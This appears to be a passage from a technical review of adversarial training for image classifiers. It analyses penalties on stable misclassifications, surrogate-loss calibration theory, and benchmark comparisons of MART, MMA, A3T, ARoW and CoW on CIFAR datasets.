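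The hard gate never penalises the stability of a correct prediction, but an image near a tie can go from no penalty to the full penalty after one small update. Few images receive any penalty once the network fits most of its training set. The soft gate changes gradually and also acts on images that are close to becoming errors, but it penalises the stability of correct predictions. On the image with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), it makes training weaken a right answer, although adversarial training is meant to strengthen right answers.

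A soft gate also raises the question of whether to let gradients flow through it. If w is the gate and s is a smooth measure of stability, the gradient of their product is

∇(w · s) = s · ∇w + w · ∇s

In gradient descent, the s · ∇w term raises the probability of the true label, more strongly when the prediction is more stable. The w · ∇s term makes the prediction less stable, more strongly when that probability is low. Treating w as a constant when computing the gradient removes the s · ∇w term, so the penalty only reduces stability and the rest of the loss has to correct the prediction. A hard gate has the same effect because its gradient is zero.

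### Replacing "stable"

One unperturbed output is enough to tell whether a prediction is wrong, but stability depends on every point in the perturbation ball. A single point with a different label makes S(x) zero, so the program has to search for one. Let ŷ be the label predicted at x. At any other point x′, its lead over the strongest rival is

m(x′) = z_ŷ(x′) − max over i ≠ ŷ of z_i(x′)

The lead is positive where the network still predicts ŷ and negative where its prediction has changed. Ignoring ties, a prediction is stable exactly when the smallest lead in the ball is positive. Unlike the indicator, the lead has a useful gradient almost everywhere, so PGD can search for the smallest lead.

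The sigmoid function, σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), turns the lead into a number between 0 and 1. It is the probability of ŷ divided by the combined probability of ŷ and its strongest rival. If the prediction is stable, this number is at least 1/2 everywhere in the ball, so

S(x) ≤ 2 · min over x′ in B_ε(x) of σ(m(x′))

A search that misses the weakest point returns a value that is too high. The inequality still holds, but training effort then goes to errors that are already fragile.

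### What should an attack maximise?

The attack in adversarial training looks for the point with the highest cross-entropy on the true label. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this is the wrong target even for ordinary robustness. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error indicator, so minimising it during training limits the number of errors. But an attack that maximises it is not guaranteed to find an error, because the bound can rise while the indicator stays at 0.

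Their example has ten classes and an attacker who can reach two points in the ball. At point A, the true label has a probability of 0.11, one rival has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. At point B, the true label has 0.49 and one rival has 0.51. The prediction is correct at A and wrong at B, but the cross-entropy is 2.21 at A and only 0.71 at B. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks A and misses the adversarial example at B. The model then trains on a point it already classifies correctly, so training is not guaranteed to lower robust error.

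The proposed remedy gives attacker and trainer different objectives. For each class j other than the true one, the attacker maximises the negative margin,

M_j(x′) = z_j(x′) − z_y(x′)

and keeps the perturbation with the highest value across all classes. If that value is positive, the perturbation causes an error. If the true maximum is not positive, no adversarial example exists. The trainer still minimises cross-entropy at the chosen point. Standard adversarial training is a zero-sum game because the trainer minimises the same quantity that the attacker maximises, whereas this version is not.

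Schwinn and colleagues provide independent evidence that the attacker's choice of loss matters, though the effect is usually moderate. They ran the same attack with different losses on 19 models. A margin loss broke more predictions than cross-entropy on 15 of them, by 19 percentage points on one model and by 0.7 to 6.2 points on the others. Cross-entropy did better on the other four, by at most about one point.

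The benefits for training are less certain. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of their attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack). They compared it with other networks trained on ten-step attacks, testing all of them with APGD, the self-tuning form of PGD in AutoAttack. At the end of training, accuracy under attack was 44.12% with BETA, 42.62% with plain adversarial training and 41.33% with TRADES. For the best version of each network from any point in training, the figures were 44.32%, 44.36% and 43.34% respectively.

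The gain over plain adversarial training thus came from avoiding robust overfitting, a drop in robust test accuracy late in training. Small differences in these results are weak evidence. The final network from plain adversarial training scored only 39.45% under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually weaker than APGD.

In draft replies headed *A message to the AC*, the researchers agree with peer reviewers that a gradient search may not find the largest margin in a neural network. They say their result is about the true maximum, not the point an algorithm returns. They also concede that BETA needs a separate perturbation for each incorrect class and then discards all but one. That takes nine searches per image with ten classes and 999 with a thousand.

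### Attacking an input that is already wrong

When the network misclassifies the unperturbed image, neither cross-entropy on the true label nor M_j is suitable for testing stability, because raising either tends to strengthen the wrong label. On the truck photograph, the attack may end at a point where "ship" has probability 0.9, even though a small step in the opposite direction might have changed the prediction to "truck".

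The remedy is to attack the network's own label, ŷ, instead of y. This turns the search for the largest M_j into a search for the smallest lead, m(x′). Robey and colleagues' result does not depend on y being the true label, so it still holds. The prediction is fragile if the best perturbation gives some other class a positive margin over ŷ. An attack aimed only at the true label would take less computation, but it could miss a point where the prediction changes from ship to aeroplane.

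Using the wrong attack in testing overstates robust misclassification. A training penalty based on the same attack lowers the network's confidence in "ship" at a point where that confidence is especially high, even if the label already changes elsewhere in the ball.

AutoAttack's standard evaluation does not attack such images, so it cannot measure their stability. Its code first runs the network on the unperturbed images and marks the correctly classified ones. Each of the four attacks then runs only on images that are still marked. The program returns initially misclassified images unperturbed, so comparing the network's labels on the original and returned images would make every initial error look stable.

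The same program can measure robust misclassification if the user supplies the network's own predictions in place of the true labels. Every image then counts as correct at the start, and the attacks look for any change of label. The accuracy that the program reports is the share of images whose predicted label the attacks failed to change. Robust misclassification is the share of images whose prediction was wrong and did not change under attack. In the standard settings, the targeted attacks try nine alternative labels, which covers every alternative in CIFAR-10 but only nine of 99 in CIFAR-100.

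### An illustrative penalty

Multiplying the two replacements gives a generic penalty on stable errors:

G(x) = (1 − p_y(x)) · σ(m(x*))

Here x* is the point where the search found the smallest lead. The product of indicators is at most 4G, and an engineer would add a weighted G to an existing loss. The formula is an illustration, not a published method.

With two classes, σ(m(x*)) is the probability the model assigns at x* to the label it originally predicted. The table gives the penalty for four hypothetical versions of the truck photograph.

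| Prediction at x | p_y(x) | σ(m(x*)) | G, soft gate | Penalty with hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and stable | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Wrong and fragile | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Correct and stable | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Correct and fragile | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0 |

The stable error has the highest penalty under either gate. But under the soft gate, a correct and stable prediction has a higher penalty than a correct and fragile one, so G alone would reduce robust accuracy. Another part of the loss, such as an adversarial training term, has to keep correct predictions stable.

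For the stable error, G falls at a rate of 0.126 as the "truck" logit rises relative to the "ship" logit at x, and at 0.168 as it does so at x*. Stopping the gradient through the gate reduces the first rate to zero and leaves the second unchanged. With a hard gate, the rates are zero and 0.24.

Suppose training raises the "truck" logit by 0.5 relative to "ship" at both points. The probability of "truck" rises from 0.30 to 0.41 at x, and the probability of "ship" falls from 0.60 to 0.48 at x*, so G drops from 0.42 to 0.28. The network still classifies the photograph as a ship, but a perturbation can now change its answer. With more than two classes, raising "aeroplane" at x* could also make the error fragile without bringing the network closer to the correct answer.

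### When minimising the surrogate minimises the error

A surrogate loss that is an upper bound on the error guarantees few errors only if training can bring it close to zero. When the labels are uncertain or the network is limited, the lowest achievable surrogate loss may be well above zero, and the classifier that reaches it may not be the one with the fewest errors. If the surrogate is calibrated, the prediction that minimises its expected value at an individual input also minimises the expected error there.

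The theory mostly deals with two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. The network produces one score, f(x), whose sign is the prediction. A margin loss φ(α) depends only on α = y · f(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. If p_y = σ(α), cross-entropy is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−α)), and the soft error weight is the sigmoid loss, 1 / (1 + e^α).

Fix an input x, and let η be the probability that its label is +1. The expected surrogate loss there is

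C(x) = η · φ(f(x)) + (1 − η) · φ(−f(x))

A surrogate is calibrated if, for every input and every η, bringing C close enough to its minimum also brings the expected 0-1 loss as close as desired to its own minimum. In ordinary classification, a convex loss with a derivative at zero is calibrated exactly when that derivative is negative. (A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points.) The logistic loss is calibrated because it is convex and its derivative at zero is negative.

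Bao and colleagues proved that no convex surrogate is calibrated for the adversarial 0-1 loss over linear models. In their setting, f(x) = θ · x, the weight vector θ has length 1, and the attacker can move x by up to γ. The worst move lowers the margin α by γ, so the adversarial 0-1 loss is 1 whenever α ≤ γ.

The proof relies on inputs whose two labels are almost equally likely. When they are exactly equally likely (η = 1/2), the expected surrogate loss at score α is the average of φ(α) and φ(−α). Because φ is convex, this average is never lower than φ(0), so a score of zero minimises the expected surrogate loss. But a score of zero lies on the decision boundary, where an attacker can cause an error whichever label is true.

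With γ = 0.1, a score of 0 has an expected logistic loss of 0.693 and an adversarial 0-1 loss of 1. A score of 0.5 has a higher expected logistic loss, 0.724, but its adversarial 0-1 loss is only 0.5, because the attacker cannot change the prediction and the prediction is right half the time. In a simulated example by Bao and colleagues, a linear classifier trained with a convex hinge loss left 10.4% of points within reach of the decision boundary, compared with 1.2% for one trained with a non-convex ramp loss. However, the hinge classifier made fewer ordinary errors.

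The original 2020 paper defined calibration incorrectly. The corrigendum re-proves the main results under the correct definition and withdraws the claim that calibration always implies consistency, the corresponding property for a whole data distribution. It also adds an exception for convex losses, which can be calibrated if η is always at least a fixed distance from 1/2.

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) extended the negative result beyond linear models in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*. They showed that a loss fails whenever a score of zero is among the minimisers of φ(α) + φ(−α). This rules out the soft error weight as well as cross-entropy, because for the sigmoid loss that sum equals 1 at every score. Shifting the sigmoid by some τ > 0 repairs it:

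φ(α) = 1 / (1 + e^(α − τ))

With a shift of τ = 1, the expected loss when both classes are equally likely (η = 1/2) is 0.731 at a score of zero and falls towards 0.5 as the score moves away in either direction. The shifted loss therefore discourages scores near zero. Meunier and colleagues proved that it is calibrated but could not prove that it is consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed later settled the question by showing that a loss φ is adversarially consistent for every distribution exactly when the lowest value of (φ(α) + φ(−α))/2 over all scores α is below φ(0). The shifted sigmoid meets this condition, and no convex loss does.

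In the standard counterexample for convex losses, both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε, and the classifier gives a tiny positive score everywhere except at the centre, where it gives a tiny negative one. As the scores shrink, the surrogate loss approaches its minimum. Yet every point is within ε of the centre, so an attacker can make every prediction wrong, while a constant classifier would be wrong only half the time.

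*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows when such failures occur. For data with a probability density, a typical convex loss is consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique, apart from differences that do not affect that error. This holds for two bell curves of equal width if ε is less than half the distance between their centres, and for two with the same centre but different widths at every ε. There is still no general test for realistic data.

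Frank's 2025 paper adds bounds on how fast robust error falls as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum. For the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1, the excess robust error is at most about 11.3 times the excess surrogate loss on any distribution, though Frank notes that the constant may not be the best possible. If some classifier has zero robust error, the factor for any of these losses is 1/φ(0). For the logistic loss this is 1/0.693, the same factor that turned cross-entropy into the bound −log₂ p_y.

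The negative results have less practical force when examples of different classes are more than 2ε apart. A classifier with zero robust error then exists, and Meunier and colleagues showed that in this case every surrogate calibrated in ordinary classification is adversarially consistent. Perturbation limits in photograph benchmarks are meant to be small enough to leave the true label unchanged, so these benchmarks may come close to this case. But consistency assumes an unrestricted choice of classifier, and a real network may be unable to represent the best one. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) addresses this limitation with bounds for restricted families of classifiers. It covers multi-class adversarial training with a new group of smooth losses, though the bounds also depend on how well the chosen family can minimise the surrogate.

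These theorems are all about robust error, which has different minimisers from robust misclassification. For an input with η = 1/2, a linear model's score of zero is fragile and so cannot be a stable error, whereas any stable prediction is a stable error half the time. Convex losses tend to leave uncertain inputs near the boundary, which is therefore harmful for robust error but not for robust misclassification. But a classifier whose predictions are all fragile has zero robust misclassification, no matter how inaccurate it is, so robust misclassification cannot be the only training objective.

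### Adding a cost for abstaining

A loss can also include a cost for declining to answer. Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, studied two-class models that abstain when the score is between −ρ and ρ. An error costs 1 and an abstention costs d, which is less than 0.5. For linear models facing perturbations of up to γ, their adversarial loss is

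(1 − d) · 1[α < −ρ + γ] + d · 1[α ≤ ρ + γ]

With d = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, an input with α = 0 has a loss of 0.2 because the model abstains under every permitted perturbation. An input with α = −0.45 has a loss of 1. The model abstains on the unperturbed input, but an attacker can push α to −0.55 and produce a wrong answer.

Shah and colleagues proved that convex surrogates are not calibrated for this loss either. A class of non-convex surrogates that works when the classifier cannot abstain also fails. They propose shifted versions of the double ramp and double sigmoid losses, which have a step for each threshold. They support these with numerical checks of the calibration conditions and tests on synthetic data, but give no proof.

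This loss does not distinguish stable errors from other errors. An input with α = −0.9 is wrong under every permitted perturbation, yet it receives the same loss as the one with α = −0.45, on which the model abstains until an attacker perturbs it. With the same γ, a rule that abstains only on fragile predictions would abstain only when |α| ≤ 0.1, so the inputs at −0.9 and −0.45 would both be stable errors. For linear models, this rule corresponds to the ordinary reject-option loss with ρ = γ and no attacker, which is 1 for a stable error, d for a fragile prediction, and 0 for a correct and stable prediction.

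## How does MART treat misclassified examples, and does it help?

Misclassification Aware adveRsarial Training (MART) is a form of adversarial training that multiplies a consistency term by the soft error weight, 1 − p_y(x), so the term is strongest where the network gives the true label a low probability. The consistency term shrinks when a wrong prediction becomes stable, so MART is not a penalty on stable errors. MART did well in its original experiments, but most of its advantage disappeared when other researchers tested it with stronger attacks.

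### The experiment behind MART

An adversarial example is not strictly defined for an image that the network already misclassifies, but adversarial training perturbs such images anyway. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, asked how much these images contribute to robustness.

They first trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training at ε = 8/255. They took the 13% of training images it misclassified and an equal number it classified correctly, then retrained the same network several times. Each time, they changed the treatment of one set and otherwise trained as before, with a ten-step PGD attack. They then measured robust accuracy on test images with a 20-step PGD attack (PGD-20).

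| Change during retraining | Applied to the misclassified set | Applied to the correctly classified set |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Robust accuracy drops sharply | Slight effect |
| Weak one-step attack | Almost no effect | Robust accuracy tends to fall |
| Extra KL consistency term | Clear improvement | Smaller improvement |

The loss applied to misclassified images thus matters a great deal. The images also have to be perturbed, but the strength of the attack on them hardly matters. Gui and colleagues' comparison in single-step training supports this second point.

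The experiment does not separate the effect of an image being misclassified from the effect of it being difficult. All the images in the misclassified set are hard for the network, whereas a typical set of correctly classified images is mostly easy. Adding a set of images that the network only just classified correctly would have helped to distinguish the two effects. The experiment also measured the benefit of the consistency term by robust accuracy on test images, which does not show whether the network's remaining errors became more or less stable.

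### From a count of errors to a trainable loss

MART's derivation starts with indicators. Let x′ be a point in the perturbation ball that maximises the error indicator 1[f(x′) ≠ y]. For a correctly classified image, the risk is the same as in plain adversarial training:

1[f(x′) ≠ y]

For a misclassified image, MART adds a term for disagreement between the two predictions:

1[f(x′) ≠ y] + 1[f(x) ≠ f(x′)]

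Wang, Zou and colleagues reason that lowering the ordinary adversarial risk may be too hard here, because the network cannot classify the image correctly even without a perturbation. The extra term at least encourages a stable output. Correctly classified images do not need it, because f(x) = y makes the two indicators identical. Averaged over n training images, the full risk is

(1/n) Σ { 1[f(x′_i) ≠ y_i] + 1[f(x_i) ≠ f(x′_i)] · 1[f(x_i) ≠ y_i] }

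The added product equals 1 only when the true label, the label predicted at x and the label predicted at x′ all differ. With two classes this cannot happen, so MART's risk is the same as that of plain adversarial training. With more classes, the formula does not determine the product's value when x is misclassified. Every point where the prediction is wrong then maximises the error indicator, including x itself, and choosing x′ = x makes the product zero. In practice, what the added term penalises therefore depends on the attack that picks x′.

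MART picks x′ with PGD on the ordinary cross-entropy and replaces each indicator with a smooth function.

| Indicator | Replacement |
|---|---|
| 1[f(x′) ≠ y] | BCE(x′, y), the boosted cross-entropy |
| 1[f(x) ≠ f(x′)] | KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) |
| 1[f(x) ≠ y] | 1 − p_y(x) |

The loss for one image is then

BCE(x′, y) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · (1 − p_y(x))

where λ sets the strength of the consistency term. The boosted cross-entropy adds a margin term to the usual loss:

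BCE(x′, y) = −log p_y(x′) − log( 1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′) )

The second part of MART's boosted cross-entropy loss grows as the probability of the strongest wrong class approaches 1. Wang, Zou and colleagues added this part because perturbed images need a more complicated decision boundary than clean ones, and so a stronger classifier. The second part can't exceed the first, which is the ordinary cross-entropy, so the boosted loss is between one and two times the ordinary cross-entropy. With two classes, it is exactly twice as large.

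MART's training loss applies the consistency term to correctly classified images as well as misclassified ones, because it uses a soft weight instead of an indicator. Wang, Ye and colleagues describe the term as added only on misclassified images, which is true of the risk written with indicators.

The loss also has no cross-entropy term on the unperturbed image x. The true label affects the network's output at x only through the factor 1 − p_y(x) and, indirectly, through training at x′, which also changes the output nearby.

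### A stable error can lower the loss

Take a problem with three classes, A, B and C, and an image whose true label is A. On the clean image the network gives the probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and so predicts B. On the perturbed copy it gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and predicts C. The divergence is

0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.6) = 0.55

Multiplying by the soft error weight of 0.8 gives 0.44. The boosted cross-entropy is −ln 0.1 − ln 0.4 = 3.22. With λ = 5, the total loss is about 5.43.

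Suppose training changes the prediction on the perturbed copy back to B, and the network predicts B everywhere else in the ball. The error is now stable. MART's added indicator term falls from 1 to 0, while a penalty on robust misclassification, 1[f(x) ≠ y] · S(x), rises from 0 to 1. Both terms apply only to wrong predictions, but MART's penalises fragile errors and the other penalises stable ones. The illustrative penalty G in the previous section used the same soft error weight as MART but multiplied it by a measure of stability instead of fragility.

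The boosted cross-entropy has the opposite effect, because it compares the perturbed copy with the true label. The table shows how the two parts of the loss combine when λ = 5 and x′ is held fixed, as it is during a training step.

| Output at x | Output at x′ | Boosted cross-entropy | Weighted consistency term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | C (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 3.22 | 2.21 | 5.43 |
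| B (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | B (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 2.81 | 0 | 2.81 |
| B (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | A (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.58 | 2.51 | 3.09 |
| A (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | A (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |

The loss is by far the lowest when the network classifies both the clean and perturbed copies correctly, so MART still favours the right label where the network can learn it. But the loss is higher when only the perturbed copy is classified correctly (3.09) than when both copies get the same wrong label (2.81). This order reverses when λ is below about 4.5.

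A single training step from the first row shows the same conflict. At x′, the boosted cross-entropy raises the logit of A at a rate of 1.05 and that of B at 0.15. The consistency term raises A at 0.40 and B at 1.60. Together they raise B faster than A, at 1.75 against 1.45, so the network's prediction for the perturbed copy moves towards B, the label it wrongly gave the clean image.

*A3T* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2022) argues that consistency terms reinforce correct and incorrect predictions equally, and that MART shares this drawback. The paper also says the consistency term has some benefit, because it offsets the very hard examples that the standard attack makes from misclassified images.

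### The original results

MART had a clear lead in its own paper. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with λ = 5. The last column gives accuracy under a PGD attack that uses the margin-based loss of Carlini and Wagner (CW).

| Method | Natural | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.44% | 47.55% | 45.98% |
| MMA | 84.76% | 48.33% | 45.77% |
| TRADES | 82.90% | 50.25% | 48.29% |
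| MART | 83.07% | 55.57% | 54.87% |

On WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network, MART's lead over TRADES under PGD-20 was smaller, at 2.2 points for the best version of each network from any point in training and 4.2 points at the end of training. With 500,000 extra unlabelled images, which a separate network labelled first, MART reached 65.04% under PGD-20, compared with 63.10% for a method based on TRADES, though its natural accuracy was 3.4 points lower.

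Wang, Zou and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the loss, using a ResNet-18 with λ = 6. Robust accuracy fell when they took out the consistency term, the soft error weight or both. The weight helped throughout training, while the consistency term mainly limited overfitting after epoch 80. Replacing the boosted cross-entropy with the ordinary one also lowered robust accuracy, and applying it to clean images instead of perturbed ones caused severe overfitting late in training.

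These tests support the complete loss better than they support the idea of focusing on errors. Because 1 − p_y is always below 1, deleting it at a fixed λ strengthens the consistency term on every image. The resulting drop might come from making that term too strong overall rather than from losing the distinction between right and wrong predictions. Lowering λ to keep the average strength the same would have made the comparison fairer.

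Another test applied the weighted term to 0%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, and robust accuracy rose steadily with the share. Because the images were chosen at random, the test shows only that applying the term to more images helped. The paper nonetheless presents the result as evidence for treating correctly classified and misclassified images differently.

The paper also checked that MART was not merely hiding the gradients that attacks use, a problem known as gradient masking. Stronger attacks succeeded more often than weaker ones, attacks with access to the network did better than attacks without it, and a gradient-free attack did no better than PGD. Later tests found a weakness that these checks did not detect.

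### Re-tests with stronger attacks

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, compared plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART by using each to train a WideResNet-28-10 under the same conditions. They tested the trained networks with the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack and with MultiTargeted, which targets wrong classes one at a time. MART beat plain adversarial training by 1.13 points when the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 alone. With 500,000 extra images, MART fell 0.16 points behind, which is less than the variation between repeated runs of plain adversarial training.

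They found that MART tends to produce moderate gradient masking against weak attacks such as PGD-20. In the most extreme case, a very large network trained with MART and extra data had 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 but 60.63% under the stronger attacks. They also found that averaging a network's parameters over training improved plain adversarial training by 1.41 points on CIFAR-10 alone, more than MART did.

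Later papers that use MART as a baseline report similar results. The table lists natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, followed by accuracy under the strong attacks. The ARoW paper is *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, the DUCAT paper is *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), and the most recent results come from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

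| Test | Plain adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 84.85 / 50.80 | 82.74 / 51.91 | 80.51 / 51.93 |
| The same, with extra images | 90.93 / 58.41 | 88.36 / 59.45 | 90.45 / 58.25 |
| ARoW paper, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.02 / 53.98 | 85.86 / 54.31 | 83.17 / 51.84 |
| The same, ResNet-18 | 82.42 / 49.30 | 82.41 / 49.63 | 74.87 / 49.61 |
| DUCAT paper, ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 79.67 / 47.62 | 77.93 / 46.70 |
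| Activation paper, ResNet-18 | – | 84.02 / 46.98 | 81.92 / 45.88 |

MART's advantage depends on the attack. In the ARoW paper's test on the larger network, MART led plain adversarial training by 0.3 points under PGD-20 but trailed it by 2.1 under AutoAttack. In the 2026 results, it led TRADES by 0.5 points under PGD-20 but trailed it by 1.1 under AutoAttack. The ARoW paper traced the gap to particular attacks, reporting that MART had 56.30% accuracy under the AutoAttack component that uses cross-entropy but only 51.87% under the one whose loss is unaffected by rescaling the logits.

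Results on CIFAR-100 are more mixed. In the ARoW paper, MART scored 29.68% under AutoAttack, ahead of TRADES at 29.07% and plain adversarial training at 28.66%. In the 2026 results, it was again behind TRADES, with 22.19% against 23.05%.

Altinisik and colleagues list a much more favourable figure for MART, 55.69% under AutoAttack, for a WideResNet-34-10 trained without extra data. They used a model from the MART project's code repository. The ARoW paper's own run on the same type of network reached only 51.84%. The higher figure also exceeds the 54.58% that MART's original paper reported for this architecture under the CW attack, which is surprising because AutoAttack should be harder to withstand.

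MART has lower natural accuracy than plain adversarial training in every table row that includes both methods. As with TRADES, the extra errors may well include stable ones, but none of these papers counted them.

### MMA: train on the clean image

Max-Margin Adversarial training (MMA), developed by Ding and colleagues, applies a hard gate to choose the input on which to train:

CE(x′, y) if f(x) = y

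CE(x, y) if f(x) ≠ y

For a correctly classified image, MMA looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, up to a maximum size, and trains on the perturbed copy. A perturbation of fixed size can push images near the boundary deep into another class, which makes the boundary unnecessarily complicated. A misclassified image has no margin to extend, so MMA trains on it unperturbed until the network classifies it correctly.

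This rule's loss on a misclassified image depends only on the probability of the true label at x, so it gives no reward for making the error stable and no direct reward for making it fragile.

MMA leaves misclassified images unperturbed, which damaged robustness in the experiment behind MART. Yet in the MART paper's comparison, MMA beat plain adversarial training by 0.8 points in accuracy under PGD-20 and 0.3 points in natural accuracy. One possible reason is that MMA rechecks each image throughout training and starts to perturb it once the network classifies it correctly, whereas the MART experiment never perturbed the images in its fixed set. MMA also changes the size of the perturbations to correctly classified images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving misclassified images unperturbed.

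Altinisik and colleagues report that MMA reaches 41.44% accuracy under AutoAttack and 84.36% natural accuracy. They list plain adversarial training at 44.04% under AutoAttack, but with a larger network.

### A3T: move the perturbed copy towards the boundary

Accuracy Aware Adversarial Training (A3T) keeps perturbing misclassified images but reverses the direction. Its attack maximises the cross-entropy on the network's own prediction, ŷ, instead of the true label. The training step then uses the true label as usual:

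x′ = the point in B_ε(x) with the highest CE(x′, ŷ)

loss = CE(x′, y)

When the prediction is correct, ŷ = y and the attack is unchanged. When it is wrong, the perturbation moves the image away from the wrong class. Altinisik and colleagues argue that the standard attack is harmful in this case because it pushes a misclassified image further into the wrong class, and the network must then learn to label that distant point correctly. A large network can do this by bending its decision boundary around individual images, which hurts accuracy on new ones.

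Their two-dimensional example has a boundary at x₁ + x₂ = 1. A point at (0.3, 0.4) belongs on the positive side but scores −0.3, so it is misclassified. With ε = 0.1, the standard attack moves it to (0.2, 0.3), which scores −0.5. A3T moves it to (0.4, 0.5), which scores −0.1. The researchers prove that, for linear models with logistic loss, A3T's point is never further from the boundary than the standard attack's.

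The same attack can test whether an error is stable, and A3T trains the model to predict the true label at the point the attack finds. A3T was not designed to reduce stable errors, but its loss can fall when one becomes fragile, if the change is towards the true label.

Altinisik and colleagues compared A3T with MART on CIFAR-10 using a WideResNet-34-10. They used ordinary cross-entropy in both methods so that MART's boosted cross-entropy would not affect the result.

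| Method | Natural | PGD-20, best version | PGD-20, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% |
| MART | 84.24% | 56.27% | 52.22% |
| A3T | 88.98% | 54.59% | 52.39% |

A3T's natural accuracy is 4.7 points higher than MART's. MART is more robust at its best, but the two are almost equally robust by the end of training. A3T reached 52.07% accuracy under AutoAttack. A combined method, which also varies the perturbation size and softens the training labels, reached 55.59%, with 87.80% natural accuracy.

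Most of A3T's apparent gain in robustness over plain adversarial training could reflect an old baseline. Altinisik and colleagues took the plain method's AutoAttack accuracy of 44.04% from a public leaderboard, which puts A3T eight points ahead. In the ARoW paper, the same type of network trained by the plain method reached 51.35%, or 53.98% with averaged parameters.

A3T also worked on text. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and perturbed the model's internal representations of words instead of the words themselves. Across six tasks, A3T averaged 88.4% accuracy without an attack and 51.9% with one, compared with 84.4% and 49.1% for plain adversarial training. Much of the lead without an attack comes from MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, on which A3T scored 88.9% and plain adversarial training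 69.8%. On the other five tasks, A3T's average lead without an attack is only about one point.

### ARoW: weight by lack of robustness

Anti-Robust Weighted regularisation (ARoW) keeps the consistency term but takes its weight from the perturbed copy instead of the clean image:

CE_smooth(x, y) + 2λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · (1 − p_y(x′))

CE_smooth is cross-entropy on the clean image with label smoothing, which takes a small share of the target probability from the true label and spreads it evenly over all classes. The consistency term is strongest where the attack lowers the true label's probability the most.

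The weight comes from an upper bound on robust error. Let z be a point in the ball where the label differs from the one at x, if there is such a point. Then

robust error ≤ P( f(x) ≠ y ) + P( f(x) ≠ f(z) and p_y(z) < 1/2 )

With two classes, the right-hand side of this bound equals robust error exactly. Without the condition on p_y(z), the bound is looser and leads to TRADES. ARoW replaces the condition with a smooth upper bound, 2(1 − p_y(z)). It also replaces the label-disagreement indicator with the KL divergence, which is not an upper bound on that indicator, so the trained loss no longer bounds robust error. The ARoW paper acknowledges this.

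On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, ARoW reached 87.65% natural accuracy and 55.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than every other method in the comparison. Label smoothing explains only part of the gain over TRADES, because ARoW without it still reached 86.83% natural accuracy and 55.01% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.86% and 54.31% for TRADES. ARoW also reduced the differences in accuracy between classes, with 74.51% natural accuracy on the worst class compared with 67.10% for TRADES.

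The appendix of the ARoW paper goes further and derives a weight that is the opposite of MART's. Boundary error covers only correct predictions, so the derivation gives more weight to images with a high p_y(x). The resulting method, Confidence Weighted regularisation (CoW), uses

CE_smooth(x, y) + 2λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · p_y(x)

The proof assumes that the true label has a probability above 1/2 whenever the prediction is correct, which may not be true with more than two classes. With K classes, the factor of 2 in the bound would have to be K. This correction changes the strength of the term, but examples with a lower true-label probability still get more weight.

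The three weights give very different penalties in the example with classes A, B and C, where the true label is A and the network predicts B on the clean image. The table leaves out λ and the factor of 2.

| Output at x′ | KL | MART | ARoW | CoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| A (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

When the model misclassifies a clean image but classifies its perturbed copy correctly, MART still heavily penalises the difference between the two predictions. ARoW reduces this penalty. CoW puts little weight on a misclassified clean image whether or not the perturbed copy is classified correctly, so of the three it gives the model the least incentive to keep its errors stable under perturbation.

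CoW nevertheless did better than MART overall. Its natural accuracy was 88.53%, against 83.17% for MART. Under the AutoAttack component that was hardest for each, CoW's accuracy was 54.79% and MART's was 51.28%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight, because CoW also applies its cross-entropy to clean images and smooths the labels.

The ARoW paper counts the test images that withstood AutoAttack under each method. It groups them by the probability that a network trained with plain adversarial training assigned to the true label, which shows where each method improved robustness.

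| Probability of the true label | MART | CoW |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 78 | 59 |
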